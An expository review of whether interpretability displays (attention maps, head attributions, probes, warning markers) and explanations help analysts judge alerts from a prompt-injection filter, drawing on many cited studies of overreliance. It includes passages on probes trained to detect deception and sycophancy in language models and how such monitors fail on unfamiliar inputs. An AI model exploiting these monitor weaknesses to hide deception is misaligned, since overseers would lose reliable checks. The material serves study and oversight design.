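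Different heads can do the same work. In 2019 Voita and colleagues trained a translation model to use as few heads as possible. It lost 38 of the 48 heads in the half that reads the source text, and translation quality hardly fell. Kadem and Zheng conclude from this and similar studies that heads specialise but models are highly redundant. They add that some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

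Other heads are normally dormant and become active only when researchers remove an earlier component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on these backup components. In an invented example, head A adds 1.0 to the difference between the attack and harmless logits, and head B, in a later layer, adds 0.1. When the builder removes A, B's contribution rises to 0.9. The total falls only from 1.1 to 0.9, so A looks unimportant even though it normally contributes nearly all of the total. To discover this, the builder would have to remove both heads or measure B's contribution while A is gone.

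It is hard to assign a job to a single head, as one of the best-studied cases shows. Given the text "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 can correctly continue with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this ability to groups of heads. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name.

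In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the signal for a name's position a single head carries. They ran the model on two sentences with the names in opposite orders, copied the part of the internal state that should hold the position from one run into the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other name. Copying from any single head in layer 8 never made the model switch. Copying from heads 6 and 10 together, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, made it switch less than 20% of the time, and copying from the combined output of the layer's heads made it switch about 48% of the time.

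The count includes only complete switches, so a head that made the other name somewhat more likely would still score zero. Leaving either head 6 or head 10 out of the group did the most damage, so these two mattered more than the rest. An operator can fairly conclude that they contribute most to a job that many heads share.

Published labels can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe head 9 of layer 9 as the strongest of the heads that copy the correct name, but Kadem and Zheng say it suppresses the correct answer. Wu and colleagues' tests support the copying label, since leaving that head out harmed the transfer of the name the most. An analyst who saw either label on a screen would have no way to check it.

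Labels for groups of heads can have better support. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2025 study in which Basile and colleagues identified heads associated with toxic language. Suppressing those heads reduced toxic output more than suppressing randomly chosen ones. A builder could put similar evidence next to a label, such as "Removing these six heads raises missed attacks from 5 to 9 a day, while removing six random heads leaves the number at 5." This would help the builder and an auditor, but the analyst still couldn't use it to determine whether the open alert is correct.

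### The argument over an "interpretability illusion"

A head may do several jobs, and several heads may share one job, so many researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an internal state, and it may hold one piece of information, such as "this user is giving orders". Researchers test a direction with the same copying procedure, called activation patching. They take the value along the direction from one run, insert it into another and see whether the output changes accordingly.

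Makelov and colleagues argue that this test can succeed on a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units, and the output is the sum of their values multiplied by fixed weights. Here the input is 1, and the patch comes from a run with input 5:

| Hidden unit | Weight in the output | Value for input 1 | Value after the patch |
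|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 |

The direction in this patch is an equal mix of the first and second units. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along this direction uses the first unit's variation to change the second, so the network outputs 5, as if the direction had stored the input. In an ordinary run, only the third unit, which the patch leaves unchanged, passes the input on. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

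They report a similar case in GPT-2's handling of the two names. An automated search found a direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, although patching the whole block slightly strengthened that preference. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, even after they removed the part with no influence on later steps.

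Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard such cases as an ordinary result of how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the check would also rule out good directions. In the small network, for example, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but when they keep only the part of its direction that can affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

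The 1.8 figure depends on a choice of scale. The part that they keep is shorter than the original direction, and stretching it back to full length makes the patch move the output to 5. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also moves the output to 5 when it is treated the same way. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this small network, which supports the broader objection even though the 1.8 does not.

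The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The disputed direction made the model switch names in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. They add that a change in preference can be a misleading measure. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

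Both papers find that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the position of the names, and that the feed-forward block contributes little or nothing. An operator who sees a label such as "hostile intent: 0.8" should therefore ask whether the builder tested the direction on new prompts and whether the component it came from contributes anything. Wu and colleagues make a related complaint about another of the experiments, in which the direction was found and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

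### "This pattern means the model is wrong"

A warning based on the model's internal state would be the most useful display of all for an analyst. Suppose the builder notices that when the filter makes an error, its score often jumps in the last two layers, and adds a red marker for such jumps. In tests, the marker appears in 60% of errors and in only 10% of correct decisions. (These numbers are invented, like the support team's.)

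That sounds like a good warning, but the filter is wrong in only about 2% of its decisions. The formula for the share of alerts that are right applies here too, with errors in place of attacks:

0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 / 0.110, or about 11%.

Roughly one marker in nine points to an error, so an analyst who overrode the filter at every marker would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

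The figure changes a great deal if the team looks at alerts and unflagged prompts separately. On an ordinary day the filter raises 293 alerts, of which 198 are false, and passes 9,707 prompts, of which 5 are attacks. If the marker's rates are the same in both groups, the day looks like this:

| | Markers on errors | Markers on correct decisions | Share of markers that point to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
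| Alerts | 119 | 10 | 93% |
| Unflagged prompts | 3 | 970 | 0.3% |
| All decisions | 122 | 980 | 11% |

The marker raises the probability that an alert is false from 68% to 93%. It is almost useless on unflagged prompts, because the team would have to read more than 300 marked, unflagged prompts to find one attack. If the team saw only the overall figure of 11%, they would ignore the marker even though it is very useful on alerts.

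Even there, overriding every marked alert would let through about 10 of the 95 attacks that the filter catches each day. Nearly half of the unmarked alerts would still be false, so a missing marker is weak evidence that an alert is real. The marker's rates would probably also differ between the two groups. In the prompt-injection detector that researchers analyzed in September 2026, false alarms and missed attacks stood out at opposite ends of the scale, so a marker that works for one may miss the other.

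The rates can also get worse on new kinds of input. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the internal states of a mid-sized language model to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it, so a perfect probe scores 1.00 and random guessing scores 0.50.

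Three of the five deception probes scored 1.00 on held-out examples of the kind used in training. On two unfamiliar sets combined, the best probe scored 0.72. Nearly all of that drop came from the set in which the answer itself was a lie, where the best score was 0.71. On the other set, only the background instructions made an answer deceptive, as in training, and the best probe still scored 0.99. Scores for the high-stakes probes all fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 when they moved from invented requests to real conversations.

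These probes are meant to detect a behaviour, not a classifier's errors, but a warning marker for errors would face the same problem. Suppose attackers change their wording, and the marker now appears in 30% of errors and 20% of correct decisions. If 2% of decisions are still errors, only 3% of marked decisions would be errors. Even a score that ranks cases well doesn't supply a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio note that no single threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data, so the team would have to set one from its own audited cases and check it again whenever the prompts change.

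### How people have responded to such displays

Carvallo and colleagues tested their highlighted words with five medical experts, who each sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The interface ran inside a platform that many doctors use to find medical evidence. It showed the model's predicted type with a probability. Depending on the condition, it marked the words with background colour, brightness or a bar underneath, or left the text plain. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5.

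The reported average ratings for the highlighted words run from 1.57 to 2.58, with bars rated lowest. Ratings for the predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, however the interface marked the words. With plain text, the experts felt they performed best and were least frustrated. They rated mental effort lowest with background colour. With five people and widely scattered ratings, these differences in workload could easily be due to chance.

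The study measured how helpful the displays seemed to the experts. Carvallo and colleagues do not report whether the experts sorted articles more accurately with any of them, so the low ratings for the highlights and the high ratings for the probability don't show whether either improved the experts' judgement. The model was right about 97% of the time in testing, so its probability was bound to seem helpful. The thousand ratings also come from only five people, who may share a dislike of marked-up text.

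*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel for lay users that sits beside a chatbot. It shows the user's age, gender, education and social status, as estimated by probes from the chatbot's internal state. Users can change these values and ask for a new answer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the internal state shown on the panel affects the chatbot's answers, which attention maps alone cannot show. They altered that state while the chatbot answered 30 questions for each attribute. From the answers, a second language model correctly identified the value they had set in at least 93% of cases. When they set social status to low, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. The probes used for these changes differed slightly from those behind the panel's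 readings, but the experiment still supports the panel much more strongly than a probe's accuracy alone.

Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the panel matched what they had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. The match rate had been 94% to 98% on the artificial conversations used to develop the probes. Over all turns, the panel was right 59% of the time for women and 70% for men.

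A reading can accurately show how the model classifies a user even when that classification is wrong. One male participant kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot's internal state classed him as female. He could recognise the error because he knew the correct answer. A support analyst would find an error harder to recognise, because nobody has told the analyst whether the prompt on the screen is an attack. Nearly half of the participants also found biased behaviour by changing the values on the panel, including shorter or less detailed answers for some groups.

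Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly. One said that a correct description "made me trust the chatbot more". But a chatbot can infer a person's age correctly and still give bad travel advice. An analyst might likewise trust a filter too much because its display correctly identifies a prompt's language.

Sixteen of the nineteen participants were students or researchers, and the study recorded attitudes and remarks but did not include a controlled test of whether the panel helped people catch errors. Bajwa and Poesio later built an interface, inspired by the panel, that lets a user paste a conversation and see a score for every word. Their experiments evaluated the probes but did not test what people would conclude from the scores.

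### Supported and unsupported inferences

| What the operator sees | Supported inference | Unsupported inference | Evidence needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High attention weight on a word | This head gave that position a high weight | The word caused the decision | New scores after deleting the word, alone and together with similar phrases |
| Words shaded by average attention | Their positions had high average weights in the layers included | The model relied on these words and ignored the rest | New scores after deleting the shaded words, and after deleting the others |
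| A head with a large contribution to "attack" | By this calculation, its output pushed the score up on this prompt | Detecting attacks is this head's job | Removal tests on many prompts, with random heads for comparison and a check for backups |
| A probe reading, such as "Portuguese" | The internal state resembles that of Portuguese prompts | The filter uses the language in its decision | A change in the score when the builder alters that part of the state |
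| A warning pattern | The state resembles those of some past errors | This decision is probably wrong | The pattern's rates in recent audited cases, separately for alerts and unflagged prompts |

Most of the evidence behind this table comes from experiments on models. Of the people studied, the medical experts are the closest to operators, but the published results cover their opinions of the display and not their errors. Researchers could get direct evidence by having analysts judge old alerts with known answers, giving only some of them a layer or head view. The researchers would have to count both the filter errors the analysts caught and the correct alerts they wrongly overrode.

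## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested case-by-case explanations by asking 57 people to audit 20 alerts from a model that detects attacks on drone networks. The model was right on 14 of the alerts and wrong on six.

Nguyen and colleagues gave each participant one of three interfaces and recorded their decisions before and after they used it. A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third also had a dashboard with SHAP charts, counterfactuals, curves for single features and a tool for changing a value and rescoring the alert. The rest got the same material through a chatbot that answered their questions in ordinary sentences.

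| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, to 0.74 for the dashboard group and 0.71 for the chatbot group, but someone who agreed with the model on every alert would have scored 0.70. The people who saw only the verdict did worse than the model because they rejected too many of its correct verdicts.

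The accuracy and agreement figures also show roughly where the gain came from. If each decision was a plain yes or no to the model's verdict, the averages work out as follows:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

So the whole gain came from people accepting more of the model's correct verdicts. They caught fewer than two of the six errors with or without the dashboard, and about one with the chatbot. The dashboard's effect was still better than blind agreement, because it didn't make people agree more when the model was wrong.

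This is hard to reconcile with the fall in RSR from 0.57 to 0.29. The dashboard may have helped people correct some errors that they at first shared with the model, which RSR leaves out, while leading them to make others. Or the dashboard group may have had more correct first answers to lose. The published averages aren't enough to tell which happened.

The RSR figures are also based on very few decisions, since only six alerts came with wrong advice. The scores are spread almost as widely as if everyone had scored 0 or 1, which suggests that many people had scores based on only one or two alerts.

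The published test statistics for the reliance measures also look too large for 57 people. For RSR, the reported averages and spreads imply a value of roughly 11, not the published 38. A value of 11 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, so the difference in RSR between the verdict alone (0.57) and the chatbot (0.11) is probably real. The difference in RSR between the dashboard and the chatbot could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in RAIR.

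All participants had prior experience with AI or machine learning, so they were not typical operators. Nguyen and colleagues also chose alerts for which the model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. This forced participants to engage with the explanations but removed a cue that a calibrated score would give. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's fluent answers made wrong advice easier to accept.

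### How agreement alone can raise accuracy

An explanation that merely persuades people will raise their accuracy if the model is usually right. Let *c* be the share of advice that is right. Suppose an explanation increases the share of right advice that people follow by *a*, and the share of wrong advice that they follow by *b*. With two possible answers,

change in accuracy = *c* × *a* − (1 − *c*) × *b*.

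If 70% of the advice is right and people follow both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 4 points (7 gained from right advice minus 3 lost to wrong advice), even though they have become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

The support team's analysts are in the opposite position, because only 32% of their alerts are correct. An explanation that made them accept both correct and incorrect alerts 10 percentage points more often would lower their accuracy by 3.6 points. A display that improved decisions in an experiment where most of the advice was correct could therefore make these analysts' decisions worse.

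Some experiments leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports gains from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. Following the advice in such a study can't cause errors, so more agreement can only help. The paper acknowledges this limitation in its text but omits it from the title.

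### Explanation styles for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation on a mock-up security dashboard. The participants were 12 security analysts, who were close to being operators, and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers.

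One display showed the model's confidence as bars and colours. Another gave a reason in two or three sentences written by a language model. A third gave a counterfactual, in some cases with sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar first, then a written reason if the analyst asked.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
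| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, 0–100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score, 0–100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both did significantly better than the other two but did not differ significantly from each other. The counterfactual took the most effort. If these figures held in practice, analysts could gain 17 points of accuracy over a plain confidence bar while spending less than a second more on each alert.

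That is a large effect, but the study's design can't show that it comes from better judgement. Every group received an explanation, and Rajhans doesn't report how often the model's recommendations were right or how accurate people's decisions were when the recommendations were right and when they were wrong. If most of the recommendations were right, the display that best persuaded people to follow them would also have produced the most accurate decisions. The hybrid had the highest trust score, which is as consistent with persuasion as with better judgement.

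Two of the measures have misleading names. "Trust calibration" is a score from a trust questionnaire, and a person who trusted a bad model completely would score high on it. Rajhans calls the changes of mind with the hybrid "justified", but the definition covers every change a person makes after reading the explanation, including changes from right to wrong.

With four alerts per person, each accuracy figure is based on 96 decisions. Rajhans warns that the sample is small and treats the design advice as preliminary. Rajhans also remarks that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, but gives no separate accuracy figures for novices and analysts.

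### Earlier experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the model alone usually did better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the model was right 87% of the time, which people could have matched by always agreeing with it.

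Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right.

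On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. When people saw the model's answer and confidence, they scored 89%. When they also saw highlights explaining the model's answer, they scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the answer and confidence on the book reviews or logic questions either, and even phrases chosen by a human expert did not help significantly.

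On the beer reviews and logic questions, highlights or arguments for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, people did about 5% better with an explanation than when they saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the model less.

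They also tried an adaptive display, which added the case for the other answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on uncertain cases, as intended, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see exactly how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Everyone got the same predictions but only some people saw the weights, so only the display could explain a difference between the groups. Participants estimated a number rather than choosing a class, but the same question applies to classifiers.

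Seeing a model with only two features made people better at guessing what it would predict, but it did not make them follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where following would have helped. In another test, the model overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that amount corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held when the experiment was repeated with prices scaled down to ordinary US levels.

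Information overload seems the likely cause. In the last experiment, the transparent model's disadvantage essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note that the apartment was unusual. In another, participants priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Operators may need help noticing unusual cases more than they need a full account of the model.

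Both of these studies used lay people. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) instead tested several hundred clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and saw a model's predictions for some of the cases. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see image-based explanations of the predictions.

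Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, and the explanations did not make up for the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't show what the explanations added.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still did not recover from the models' influence, although this should have been the best case for explanations, since they accurately showed experts a bad reason. The clinicians may not have understood the images, or they may have seen the fault but had no better diagnosis.

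### What reviews and newer experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) on tasks with a fixed set of answers, like those that operators of classifiers do.

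Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without AI explanations, and they suggest that researchers give the topic less attention. That suggestion goes a little too far, because the experiments also differ in task, model and participants, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect. It also averages over good and bad explanations, so benefits on one task may cancel out harms on another.

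In the successor analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the numbers, with small human checks. Across 420 papers on generative AI, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone.

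The newer result provides little evidence about operators of classifiers, because the agents excluded experiments with simple classifiers. The association is with the gain over people working alone, and agreeing more often with a good model would also produce that gain. The association may also reflect other differences between the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

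Medical imaging is closer to the work of many operators. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when a map of the important image areas was added. The 0.8-point gain from the map was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

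Three experiments from 2026 tested explanations in other settings, and none found that people became better at telling right advice from wrong:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions correctly 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time.
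- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often. Much of the increase came from wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.
- *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the advice came as a single verdict, and by 3.8 points when the display split it by type of data. But the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

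The formula predicts the last result for a model that is right more often than not. People made more correct decisions, and the experiment found no measurable fall in how often they overruled wrong advice. That may satisfy a company that wants more correct decisions on average, but it is of little use to one that employs people specifically to catch the model's errors.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

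Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that explanations can help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, a person gains nothing by reading it and may as well accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

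Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted about as many wrong answers with the highlighted path as without it. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, they accepted fewer with the path, and an additional analysis found that their overall accuracy also rose. Solving a large maze takes much longer than following a line and checking whether it crosses a wall.

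The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. Some participants got the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. This did no better than showing no explanation. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, which both managers and designers can influence. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

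Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the maze experiments so that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path and every right answer with a good one. This kept faulty explanations from confusing the results, but it also made checking unusually reliable, which is not guaranteed with real explanations. The studies therefore show what a checkable explanation can do, but not how often a tool like SHAP produces one.

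*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a more natural setting. In the study, 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI systems during live tournaments. On some questions, a team answered first and then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Expert players can easily check a cited clue against what they know.

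The tournaments had no condition without explanations, and the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Gor and colleagues found that the features that made people trust an explanation were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. But these players erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They missed 3.9% of the chances to correct themselves and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. A display that encourages more agreement with the AI could help people like them.

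### How the two sets of results fit together

The studies differ most clearly in what people saw when the model was wrong. In the mazes, they saw a path through a wall. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same style and length. A reader could find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer only by working through the question. An explanation helps people catch errors if it looks different when the model is wrong and that difference is easier to see than the task is to do.

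A SHAP chart usually fails this test because it looks much the same for a true alert and a false one. An analyst can check a highlighted passage against the text, but has nothing to check a SHAP value of 0.35 against. This probably explains part of the drone result, since both interfaces gave people a good deal of information about the model but less that they could use to determine whether an attack had taken place.

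The difficulty of the task matters too. Most of the support team's prompts are a line or two long, and an analyst will read the whole prompt anyway, so highlighting a phrase saves almost no time, as with the small maze. But suppose users can also attach documents, and the filter flags a 30-page file. Searching it for a hidden instruction might take ten minutes. If the display opens the file at the suspicious sentence, the analyst can check in a few seconds whether that sentence is an instruction to the chatbot.

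Reading the highlighted sentence is more useful for confirming an alert than for dismissing it. If the sentence is plainly an attack, the analyst has good reason to block the user. If it is harmless, the alert may still be right, because the highlight may not show what triggered the classifier, or the attack may be elsewhere in the 30-page file. The analyst must then either search the whole file or guess.

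People also need to be able to do something once they doubt the model. The clinicians in the 2023 trial had explanations that exposed the model's bad reasons, but they still had to find the right diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were the more accurate partner (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was (*g* = −0.54). They describe one research team that used the same interface for two tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time on both:

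| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

An operator who knows the subject, such as an engineer who knows bearings, is more likely to benefit from an explanation than someone hired to work through a queue of cases. People who can recognise a bird can tell when a model has misidentified it. Most people can't recognise a fake review, so they have little basis for overruling the model, even with a good explanation.

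Finally, operators need a reason to check. The maze players accepted fewer wrong answers when offered 50 cents, but an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has an incentive to check less. An analyst who is short of time may skip even a quick check unless it is likely to find an error. Checking an alert is likely to find one, because most alerts are false. Errors are far rarer among unflagged prompts, and the display has no sentence to highlight in those prompts because the filter found nothing suspicious.

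## Why do simple explanations raise confidence too far?

In several experiments on reliance, explanations made people agree with a model more often without helping them spot its errors. People who questioned a chatbot about drone alerts, for example, usually gave up their own correct answers when the model disagreed. That looks like more confidence than the evidence supports.

An explanation may reassure people just by being there. It may make them feel that they understand a model when they don't, or be so well written that they see no reason to question it. It may also leave out the part of the model that fails. These causes often act together, but fixing one may not fix another. For instance, clearer wording won't help an analyst if the explanation omits the cases that the model gets wrong.

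### Reasons with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but contains no information. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), someone asked people who were about to use a photocopier whether they could go first. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. A real reason, being in a rush, was hardly more effective, with 94% agreeing.

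When the person asking had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference. With or without it, 24% agreed, compared with 42% for the genuine reason. People seem to ignore the content of a reason when agreeing is little trouble for them, and to consider it when agreeing is more trouble. An analyst who accepts a false alert is probably closer to the five-page case, because most of the harm falls on the blocked customer.

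A security product could easily display a placebic reason, one that gives no real information. For example, "Flagged because the prompt shows signs of malicious intent" would fit all of the support team's 293 daily alerts equally well, including the 198 false ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebic explanations of AI output as satisfying as ones they could act on. But people may like an explanation without relying on it.

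Lukassen and colleagues also ran a control, but with language models in place of people. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, mainly from its use in earlier weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned each forecast and its SHAP values into a short narrative. The same two models then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments and rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The results are therefore at most a hint about how operators would respond. A language model may give a confidence rating of 4 simply because its input is longer.

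In the first experiment, the readers had to estimate how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges:

| What the readers saw besides the forecast and its inputs | Right range | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 36% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures | 42% | 3.81 |
| The same, plus the narrative | 39% | 3.92 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Confidence rose clearly between the first row and the last, but most of the rise came from the SHAP values and accuracy figures. Adding the narrative raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not significant (p = 0.62). This experiment therefore doesn't support the paper's general claim that narratives inflate confidence.

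The second experiment used the same task to test whether the narrative's content mattered. Readers saw inputs with no narrative, the right narrative, or an irrelevant one written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the irrelevant one. The right narrative raised confidence significantly, while the irrelevant one's effect just missed significance (p = 0.051).

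Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the increase comes from the presence of text, not its content. Their evidence supports this only weakly. They found no significant difference between the right and the wrong narrative, but this doesn't show that the two have equal effects. In the first experiment, adding the right narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures had also made no significant difference, so the result of that comparison differed between experiments. Stronger evidence is that a narrative about another week did not make readers less confident, even though a careful reader would have noticed that it didn't fit the data beside it.

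The accuracy results provide little evidence about whether a good narrative could help. The second-smallest of the four error ranges was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose it would have been right 48% of the time. No group in either experiment did better, so the task may have been too hard with the information available.

Two further experiments also found no significant gain in accuracy. In one, readers studied five earlier weeks, with or without narratives, and then judged a new week that had no narrative. Their average confidence was 3.57 whether or not the earlier weeks had narratives. If narratives do raise confidence, they may have to be on the screen when the reader decides.

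### The illusion of understanding

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how a device works. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it much stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories, and strongest where people can see the parts of a mechanism.

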